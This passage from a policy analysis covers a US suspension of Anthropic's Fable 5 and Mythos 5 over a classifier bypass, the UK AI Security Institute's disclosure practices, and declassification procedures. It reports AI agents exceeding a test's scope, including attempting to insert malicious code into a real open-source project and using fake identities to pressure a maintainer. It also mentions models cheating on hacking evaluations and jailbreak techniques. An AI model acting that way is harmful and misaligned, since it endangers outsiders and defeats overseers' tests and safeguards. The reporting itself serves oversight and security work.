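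Parts of the directive's legal basis were weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that a user who gets an answer from a model never receives the technology behind it, so the exchange may not count as an export. Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted foreigners everywhere. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the customer sued on June 23. Legion LegalTech dropped the case once access returned, so the court never tested the evidence.

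### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work on a fix with several agencies. On June 26, Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

The fix was a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said any output that got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate attempts. Press accounts during the talks said officials were demanding safeguards that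 nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The government evidently settled for less, but it hasn't published the standard it applied.

Accounts of CAISI's view are hard to reconcile. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were strong overall but had one gap that worried the testers. But if CAISI thought so highly of the safeguards, it is harder to explain why the model had to come down within hours. CAISI has published neither assessment, and news that officials had halted its public reports broke on the day Fable launched.

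### Who knew what

Anthropic learned more from Amazon than from the government. On the night of the shutdown, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It described the software flaws Fable had found as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

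On June 30, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. By then, the company had run its own comparison, in which eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all produce the same demonstration.

Some outsiders also saw Amazon's report, which is still unpublished. Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris is an expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. *The Wall Street Journal*'s Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen it also thought the government had overreacted (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). An open letter against the controls drew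 nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but this is limited evidence of an overreaction because it isn't clear how many of the signers had read the report.

Other developers knew less. A source told Axios that OpenAI did not know what was happening in the talks, though officials were then asking it to limit its own new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If Anthropic's comparison was right, OpenAI needed Amazon's report to check GPT-5.5 for the same problem, but no public account shows that OpenAI received it.

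The government also left Congress out. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that nearly a week after the shutdown, the government had given no official explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the first substantial on-the-record account in July. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and wasn't "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He wouldn't confirm that Amazon had raised the alarm, and said that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't needed to sign off.

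Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The same article shows how a secret test result can get garbled. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had said that the NSA's director told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *The Economist*'s defense editor then posted that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood an authorized security exercise on internal networks. The public was left with an alarming secondhand claim and an anonymous correction, when a short NSA statement on what it had tested could have settled the matter.

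### Classified, or just unpublished?

Officials haven't said publicly whether the evidence was classified. Amazon's report probably wasn't, since a private company wrote it and Anthropic could show it to an outside consultant. The NSA's review may well have been classified. Officials gave Anthropic their evidence orally, which could mean they were protecting a secret analysis or simply rushing.

The government may also have been withholding intelligence about possible Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about such access. Any intelligence about it would probably be classified, because releasing it could reveal how the government found out.

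Suspected foreign access would explain parts of the directive that the bypass doesn't. A hole in Fable's safeguards was not an obvious reason to pull Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners. A ban on foreign users also wouldn't stop an American criminal. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had approved. But Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic fixed its filter, and that fix would not stop a spy with access to Mythos. Both concerns probably played a part, and the government may have used export controls because they were the fastest tool available.

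### Were the speed and secrecy justified?

The government had reason to worry about more than what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Fable had Mythos's abilities behind a filter with a gap in it. Other models could match what the researchers got through the gap, but a more determined attacker might have obtained something those models couldn't match. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability and that nobody had found a way past the safeguards as a whole. To settle this, someone had to find out how much an attacker could obtain with the technique. Officials say the government ran its own tests, but it hasn't released the results.

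Methods are usually kept secret so that attackers can't copy them. That reason became much weaker within hours, because the model was offline and nobody could use the technique on it. It also didn't justify withholding the government's evidence from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report.

One part of Anthropic's defense supports the government's case for acting quickly. The company called the bypass relatively simple, and attackers are more likely to find a simple technique on their own. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two by Anthropic's account,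 but it might score higher on the other two.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which would make the 90-minute deadline a last resort. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning. If so, the company had no realistic chance to fix the problem, since a fix that satisfied the government took more than two weeks.

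Critics are therefore right that outsiders couldn't judge whether the response was proportionate, because outsiders didn't know how far the bypass went, whether rival models had the same weakness, or whether a smaller step would have been enough. For example, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every security question to a weaker model while it worked on the fix. Keeping the technique secret for a few weeks was reasonable, but that didn't require keeping everything else secret.

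### What an unclassified summary could have contained

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a letter of June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had already asked Lutnick 12 questions and offered to hear secret details in a classified meeting. The table draws on their questions and adds others that the dispute raised. An official could have answered nearly all of these questions in a page or two without describing the bypass.

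| Question | What officials could have published | What the public had by July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the bypass, and when? | Agencies and dates | Unnamed sources' accounts of government tests |
| Did it unlock anything that other released models couldn't do? | Yes or no, and how many models the testers compared | Anthropic's own comparison |
| Did it work for one kind of task or many? | A one-line description | Anthropic's statement that it was narrow |
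| Had anyone misused it? | Yes, no or unknown | No official answer |
| Why did the order include Mythos 5? | A general reason, such as suspected foreign access | Unnamed sources' accounts of concern about China |
| When did officials first warn Anthropic, and what did they ask for? | A dated list of contacts | Conflicting accounts |
| What would end the restrictions? | The test that new safeguards had to pass | Lutnick's finding that safeguards were adequate, without the test |

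In an August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable danger. They described the reason for the June order as "an undisclosed national security concern" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Officials would have needed to take care with two of the answers. Confirming suspected foreign access could alert the spies involved, so officials might have had to decline that question. Naming the rival models that shared Fable's weakness would have helped attackers choose their next targets, so the summary could have given only the number of such models, while CAISI sent each developer the details about its own.

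## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and what it withholds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest foreign counterpart to the American testing center at NIST. Both belong to civilian departments, borrow models from the same developers and work with intelligence agencies. But AISI kept publishing the results of hacking tests on named American models after June 2026, when White House officials told the American center to stop issuing public reports. AISI releases less about chemistry and biology, and shares some findings only with developers, security agencies and other governments.

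### A civilian institute with intelligence partners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its main security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on protecting their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

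The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists "defence science agencies" among the bodies that work closely with AISI. These presumably include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists study chemical and biological weapons to defend against them. The factsheet doesn't describe the agencies' role, so the laboratory might write test questions, grade answers or only read the results.

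In its job advertisements, AISI has required the government's baseline check, which covers identity and criminal records. It has also preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check and asked for higher clearance for some posts. Some of the people who write its public reports therefore probably can't read GCHQ's secrets. This makes it easier for them to publish, but may leave them unaware of a threat that a cleared colleague knows about.

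When AISI released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, it said it had until then "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies" (AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). It had published some results, including the two joint tests with the Americans in 2024, but most of two years' work on more than 30 models had stayed private. It decided to publish more because AI was advancing fast enough to affect the public.

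AISI's practice has been fairly consistent since then. It publishes scores, trends and many of its software tools. It tells developers about the weaknesses it finds in their safeguards so that they can fix them, and it keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. The factsheet adds that findings inform AISI's work with "national security partners and international counterparts", but it doesn't explain who decides what each group receives.

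### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI has published many details of the range. The attack has 32 steps, crosses four sections of a company network with about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

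AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed common security standards and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker. They spent five months on it and hoped it would remain a challenge for a while, according to 陈 (2026) in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Two of the first models tested on it broke in every time.

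AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The testers gave the models only the general goal of compromising the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming, because an attacker could try again.

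AISI also published the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- The network was smaller than a typical company's, and nobody was defending it during the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.

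The error is embarrassing, and omitting it would have made the result look stronger. Because AISI disclosed it, readers can see that the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have gained that first foothold themselves. The test also didn't measure whether they could avoid detection, stay hidden for months or do damage once inside. But AISI considered the result a minimum, because the models' behavior suggested they could do more. They "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which AISI hadn't seen before (CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

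None of the published figures would help anyone break into a network, as a step-by-step account of the attacks might.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. As 陈 reported, Haigh thought it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies, given the security the NCSC usually sees. The NCSC also warned that models anyone can download usually trail the best models by four to six months, so they could probably do much the same by 2027. It advised organizations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours and retire old systems they can't maintain.

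A hospital's security manager can act on that advice without a clearance. The British report also shows that a government can describe a dangerous level of hacking ability in public. An American hospital would learn of a similar result from the NSA's classified benchmark only if officials chose to pass it on.

### The August incident report

In its second major disclosure of 2026, AISI reported a failure of its own. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they found that an AI agent had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

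The test covered seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm.

Because AISI published the number of runs for both models, readers can calculate their rates of misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the test in one of its 35 runs (about 3%), so Mythos 5 must have done so in 9 of its 43 (about 21%). The other five models never did in their combined 44 runs. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

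AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, but had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. In its own published account, OpenAI added that the prompt had named several systems as out of scope but had not explained how the agents could use the internet.

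The news reached those affected fairly quickly. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify users whom the agents had contacted. By August 5, eight days after the alert, the software developer Willison (2026) was quoting from the technical report. The public summary doesn't name the project or its maintainer, which protects a person who had no part in the test and withholds very little from readers.

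The same incident would have been harder to handle in a classified test. Before warning GitHub or the maintainer, staff would have had to write an unclassified description of what happened and get it approved by someone with authority, while the agents' messages were still online. Officials might also have been tempted to keep the incident secret, despite the American rule against classifying errors to hide them.

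AISI also used the incident to design a new test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether it would attack outsiders in a similar situation. A second AI model simulated the whole environment, so the agents couldn't reach anyone real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Because the result was public, other developers and testers could check their own models for the same behavior.

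### Hacking compared with chemistry and biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers both hacking and the two weapons-related sciences, so it shows how the institute separates what it publishes from what it withholds. The report gives many numbers on both subjects, and the main difference is how much it reveals about the tasks.

| | Hacking | Chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Success rates at four levels of human experience | Scores relative to specialists, mostly with doctorates |
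| Tasks | Results for the first three of nine stages in a simulated attack | Laboratory plans, troubleshooting and DNA design, described by type; some tasks anonymized |
| Tools for other testers | Open-source framework for building and running hacking tests | Two private sets of more than 280 questions each |
| Evidence about people | Estimates of how long a human expert would need | Trials in which people without expertise used a model |
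| Names of models | Withheld | Withheld |

Some of the biology results are quite specific. Specialists averaged 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored about 60% higher, at about 61%. In another study, people without scientific training planned the laboratory work for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. The effect on the success rate depends on how the internet group did. If 20% of that group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

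A health ministry can learn from these figures that models can help amateurs with serious laboratory work, but not which step gave the amateurs trouble or what advice they got from the model. AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks and some of its methods "to prevent misuse". That is a good reason, because a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous for years, while defenders can often fix a software flaw within days.

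Withholding the names of the models is harder to justify. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the other's. Both a business choosing between the two and a criminal would want to know which was weaker, but AISI could have named that model once its developer had fixed the problem. AISI says its report aims to show trends, not to compare companies. Leaving out the names probably also helps it keep the companies' cooperation.

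In 2026 AISI became more willing to name models in its hacking reports. In one report, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10 (AISI). AISI published the counts, so readers can see that with so few attempts the gap could easily be due to chance. AISI's list of posts up to late October shows several hacking tests of named models. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of that year's posts gives a named chatbot's score on a test of weapons-related chemistry or biology.

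### What governments share with each other

Government testers have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which mostly shares methods. According to AISI, members continued to work out best practice for evaluations at the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. In a joint exercise in 2025, the organizers also cared more about problems in the testing than about the models' scores. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, across nine languages, and Britain led the tests of hacking.

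Shared methods are useful even when the results stay secret. AISI has reported that it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and that raising the limits on computing power changed the ability it measured. In another experiment, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out that AISI was running it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent work. Testers in any country, including Americans who work on classified tests, can look for these problems in their own systems.

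Britain appears to share more with the United States than with its other partners. In April 2024, the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and share access to models. They ran joint tests in late 2024 and were still working together in July 2026 on the Kimi K3 assessment. AISI's summary of its May 2026 agreement with Australia mentions best practices and research findings but not access to models, and its summary of a June statement with Germany is even vaguer. Each summary is only one sentence, however, and may leave out a good deal.

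The American agreement's summary doesn't mention classified results. The NSA and GCHQ probably share those directly, as they have shared intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The testing network also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union, which are outside the alliance.

If AISI found that a new model could attack a brand of factory controller common in Japan, the Japanese testers would want the evidence. But the developer might have given AISI access to the model on condition that it keep the results confidential, and the NCSC might have designed the task around intelligence about foreign hackers. If an ally supplied that intelligence, Britain would normally need the ally's permission to pass it on. Japan might receive a general warning about factory controllers, or hear nothing until the developer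 published a fix.

These limits protect sources, but they may block some of the most useful exchanges of results, because testers in Tokyo or Singapore would probably miss different dangers than British and American testers do. AISI could give such partners a short description of the danger and the model's score without sharing the intelligence behind the task.

### Does Britain simply have less to hide?

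AISI can be open partly because it handles fewer secrets. Its public program has no nuclear tests, the area where secrecy is strictest, and it writes many of its own tasks instead of taking them from intelligence files. But the British government as a whole has plenty of secrets, since it has nuclear weapons, a defense laboratory and one of the world's largest electronic spying agencies. That agency's cybersecurity center helped with the Zero Energy range, and its involvement didn't prevent publication.

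A comparison with CAISI also weakens this explanation. The American center ran similar unclassified tests, and officials stopped its reports without announcing that the results had become secret. So at least part of today's difference between the two countries comes from policy. AISI may also find it politically easier to publish bad news about American companies than an American agency would.

The other objection is that AISI publishes only what the companies allow. It gets access to models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted, so like CAISI it risks a displeased developer refusing its next request. This risk probably affects what AISI publishes, and the unnamed models in the Trends Report are consistent with that. But AISI has written that Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people and that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors in simulations. Either the companies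 agreed to publication or AISI didn't need their agreement. Outsiders can't see any reports that a company persuaded AISI to drop, so these examples prove only that the companies don't block every unflattering finding.

### Have the reports helped attackers or defenders?

The evidence is limited. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test is the clearest example of a result reaching defenders in a form they could use, but it is too early to know how many organizations followed the advice.

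The wider figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of AISI's reports. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen comparably. In November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. But AI tools that find flaws probably explain far more of these fixes than any government report does, and Horne expected attacks to increase soon.

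Attackers may also be quicker to use what they read. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Criminals who read a headline about GPT-6.2 Astra learn which model is worth stealing or tricking. They could probably have guessed this anyway, since OpenAI advertises its strongest models and independent firms rank them.

AISI takes a larger risk when it publishes techniques. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to get past the defenses of the best-defended models (AISI). Developers can use such a paper to test their defenses, but attackers can try to copy the method. Whether publication was wise depends mainly on how much warning the developers had and whether they could fix the weakness.

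The available accounts don't link any attack to something AISI published. The best-documented danger from its work arose during the July test, when its agents tried to trick strangers into running malicious code.

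## Releasing part of a secret: declassification and its use for AI tests

The UK AI Security Institute can publish quickly because most of its results were never secret. In the United States, an authorized official has to declassify all or part of a classified test result before a hospital or an uncleared engineer may read it. Most declassification procedures take years, while AI models go out of date within months. But agencies have built faster procedures for software flaws and for intelligence about Russia and Serbia, and parts of both would work for AI tests.

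### How American secrets become public

The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), with the last column applying each route to AI.

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Problem for an AI test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Nobody has to; the classifying official sets a date up to 25 years away | The agency, which can claim exemptions | Far too late |
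| Mandatory declassification review | A US citizen, permanent resident or organization | The agency, then an interagency appeals panel | The requester has to know what to ask for |
| Freedom of information request | A member of the public | The agency, then the courts | Properly classified information is exempt |
| Discretionary release | Officials | The agency, the Director of National Intelligence or the president | Officials have to want it |
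| Release by Congress | The House or Senate intelligence committee | The committee, or the full chamber if the president objects within five days | Members have to hold the information already |

Congress can also order a review by law, as it did for records of the September 11 attacks. None of the schedules applies to Restricted Data, so nuclear results stay secret until the Energy Department decides to release them.

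Automatic release is the only kind that happens without a request, but it is too slow to be useful for AI. A 2026 result classified for the maximum of 25 years would be released in 2051. Britain's NCSC says downloadable models usually trail the best ones by four to six months, and even the default term of ten years is at least twenty times as long. By the time a result is released, criminals may have had the ability it describes for years, whether or not defenders knew about it.

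The release isn't really automatic either. Goitein (2023) explained in Senate testimony, *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, that several agencies first conduct lengthy "equity reviews", in which each checks the document for its own secrets. An AI test that three agencies ran with an ally's help might need four such reviews. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, was still recommending the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received on al-Qaeda before September 11.

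Review on request can be quicker, but the requester must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. Outsiders often don't know that a particular test took place.

Officials can avoid most of the delay by writing the releasable part at the start. Intelligence agencies call this part a tearline. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) defines it as a portion of an intelligence report approved for disclosure. Agencies have used tearlines to pass on terrorism warnings without exposing the source. Whoever writes a test report knows which details are sensitive and could probably write a public paragraph in an hour. A reviewer ten years later would have to work out from the file which details are sensitive. NNSA did something similar when it wrote its list of nuclear warning signs at a level that Anthropic's engineers could read.

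### How much the government classifies needlessly

Insiders have complained about overclassification for as long as the modern system has existed. Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, collected their estimates:

- A Defense Department science task force concluded in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by perhaps as much as 90%.
- Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets.
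- Carol Haave, a Defense Department official under President George W. Bush, put overclassification at 50%.

These estimates appear to be experienced people's judgments, not counts from a sample of documents, and they differ too much to settle how much classification is unnecessary. The 1970 estimate is the most relevant to AI because it concerned technical information. The examples are easier to check. In a diplomat's 2006 cable, a paragraph describing wedding customs in Dagestan, in southern Russia, was marked Confidential. In 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

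One poor classification decision can also spread widely. In fiscal 2017, the last year with public figures, officials made more than 50,000 original classification decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones, which apply earlier decisions to new material. That is close to a thousand derivative decisions for each original one. Many of the people who make derivative decisions rely on classification guides, which list what is secret, at what level and for how long. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), its inspectors examined nine guides from the Commerce Department (which includes NIST), the State Department and the defense research agency DARPA, and found faults in all but one. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment. One didn't properly specify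 when the secrecy should end. Nine guides are a small sample, but a guide with similar faults for AI tests would lead staff to classify harmless scores along with dangerous tasks.

Pfaff and Ripley put the cost of overclassification at $18 billion a year, citing earlier articles by two senators and a think tank. That figure probably covers the entire classification system, including background checks and secure rooms, so overclassification would account for an unknown part of it. They also cite a backlog of 400 million pages awaiting review. Overclassification also keeps information from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission found that excessive secrecy between agencies made it harder to piece together signs of the coming attacks. Pfaff and Ripley add that some agencies publish finished reports only on Top Secret networks, where partners with Secret clearances can't read them.

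Reviewers are understandably cautious, because they take the blame if a release causes harm. Officials who fail to protect a secret face harsh penalties, but Goitein found that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Suppose a reviewer clears 500 documents a year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm. The reviewer then has about a 39% chance of at least one harmful release, and gets no reward for the documents that helped someone. An agency that wrongly withholds a document can also release it later, but it can't take back a document it has released.

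That last argument is weaker for AI tests than for old diplomatic files. If a hospital loses its patient records to an attack that a secret report predicted, that harm can't be undone either. Urging reviewers to be braver probably won't help much while the penalties stay the same. It would be more effective for the classification guide to specify in advance that certain facts, such as a model's overall score, are unclassified. If something went wrong, a reviewer could then defend the decision by citing the guide.

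### How agencies decide whether to reveal software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the existing procedure closest to an AI hacking test. When US agencies find a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, they use the VEP to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, law enforcement or military hacking.

The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies have five days to explain how disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes. If the decision is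 to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it.

The members include the NSA, the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce, Homeland Security, State and Treasury, as The Washington Times (2017) reported when the government published a revised charter. They weigh the flaw's severity, the number of people who could become victims and any threat to critical infrastructure against the flaw's value to spies, the police and the military. The charter's default is disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. No member represents software makers or the public.

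The published record is thin. According to the text on GovInfo, the US Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must include an unclassified appendix with only two figures: how many flaws agencies disclosed, and how many of those have known fixes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first figure as 39, including 29 new flaws and 10 that agencies had earlier decided to keep secret, and the second as unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The law covers years back to 2018, but when Zero Day reported on the appendix, it was the only one the office had released.

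Officials had long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that held for the new ones in 2023, agencies reviewed about 32 and kept about three. But they also disclosed 10 flaws they had withheld in earlier years, and at three a year, it would take more than three years to accumulate that many. Either they released an unusually large share of their withheld flaws in 2023, or they had been keeping more than the 90% claim suggests. The claim also leaves out flaws that agencies bought under nondisclosure agreements or received from foreign governments on similar terms, which are exempt from review.

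A new flaw that a model finds during a government test fits the VEP almost exactly. The main difficulty is volume. The process disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month of 2026, many of them probably found with AI. A board that takes days over each flaw can't keep up. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who oversaw cybersecurity policy for President Obama, argue that the process must change to handle the many flaws found with AI.

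It is also unclear how flaws found with the classified benchmark would reach the people who could fix them. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that Executive Order 14409 sets up the benchmark without explaining this. The order did create the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found the government's promises about the clearinghouse overblown but thought it could still help organizations decide what to fix first.

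The government has a weaker case for keeping scores of a model's overall hacking ability secret than for keeping software flaws secret. When the NSA discloses a flaw, it loses a way into foreign computers. It loses nothing comparable by announcing that a model can break into company networks, because it can go on using the model. But the benefit of disclosing scores is less certain. Developers can fix a flaw, but nobody can remove an ability from a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so defenders can only prepare.

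The default of disclosure and the short deadlines would suit AI tests, but a yearly review would be too slow because several new models may come out between reviews.

### Releasing intelligence on Russia and Serbia within days

In October 2021, intelligence officials told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how the White House made parts of this intelligence public. Officials looked for commercial satellite photographs showing the same troops as the secret photographs. They combined these with news reports and a few details cleared for release, and gave them to *The Washington Post*, which published its story on December 3.

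The next attempt showed how much a release depends on evidence. On February 3, 2022, officials announced that Russia planned to fake an attack, including a film of the victims, as an excuse to invade. When an Associated Press reporter asked for proof, the State Department's spokesman only repeated the allegation. Two weeks later there was an explosion in separatist Donetsk, and Russia invaded soon afterward. White House spokesman John Kirby believed the warnings had gained "at least a week", which is difficult to confirm.

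The process was even faster in 2023. On September 27, an intelligence agency told the White House that Serbian forces were gathering near Kosovo. Staff rewrote the details to hide how the agency knew, and sent the text to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for clearance. Kirby briefed reporters two days later. European governments pressured Serbia, Britain announced more troops for Kosovo, and Serbian forces began to withdraw within days. The diplomatic pressure may have mattered more than the publicity, and Serbia may never have intended to invade.

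By then the office had a standard form for each request, covering the deadline, the source of the intelligence, the reason for releasing it, who would use it and the exact words to clear. Officials learned to request single facts, maps or graphics, since agencies resisted releasing whole reports. They also required high-confidence intelligence, because of the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Fewer than 10 people handled the requests at the director's office, so processing them quickly didn't require a large staff.

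As in these cases, the information from an AI test loses value quickly, and the fact that matters can usually be separated from how officials learned it. A public benchmark score, like a commercial satellite photograph, can let outsiders check part of a claim that rests on secret evidence. The one-page form would need only small changes, such as lines for the model version and whether its safeguards were on.

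The program was also selective by design, with White House officials releasing secrets when doing so served their goals. Critics told Calabresi that a future administration could use the same process for political advantage. A similar program for AI would probably publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep those of American models secret, a pattern already visible in CAISI's list of reports. Secrets were released quickly because the White House was interested in the story, and a dull but important test result wouldn't attract that interest.

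### Kimi K3, line by line

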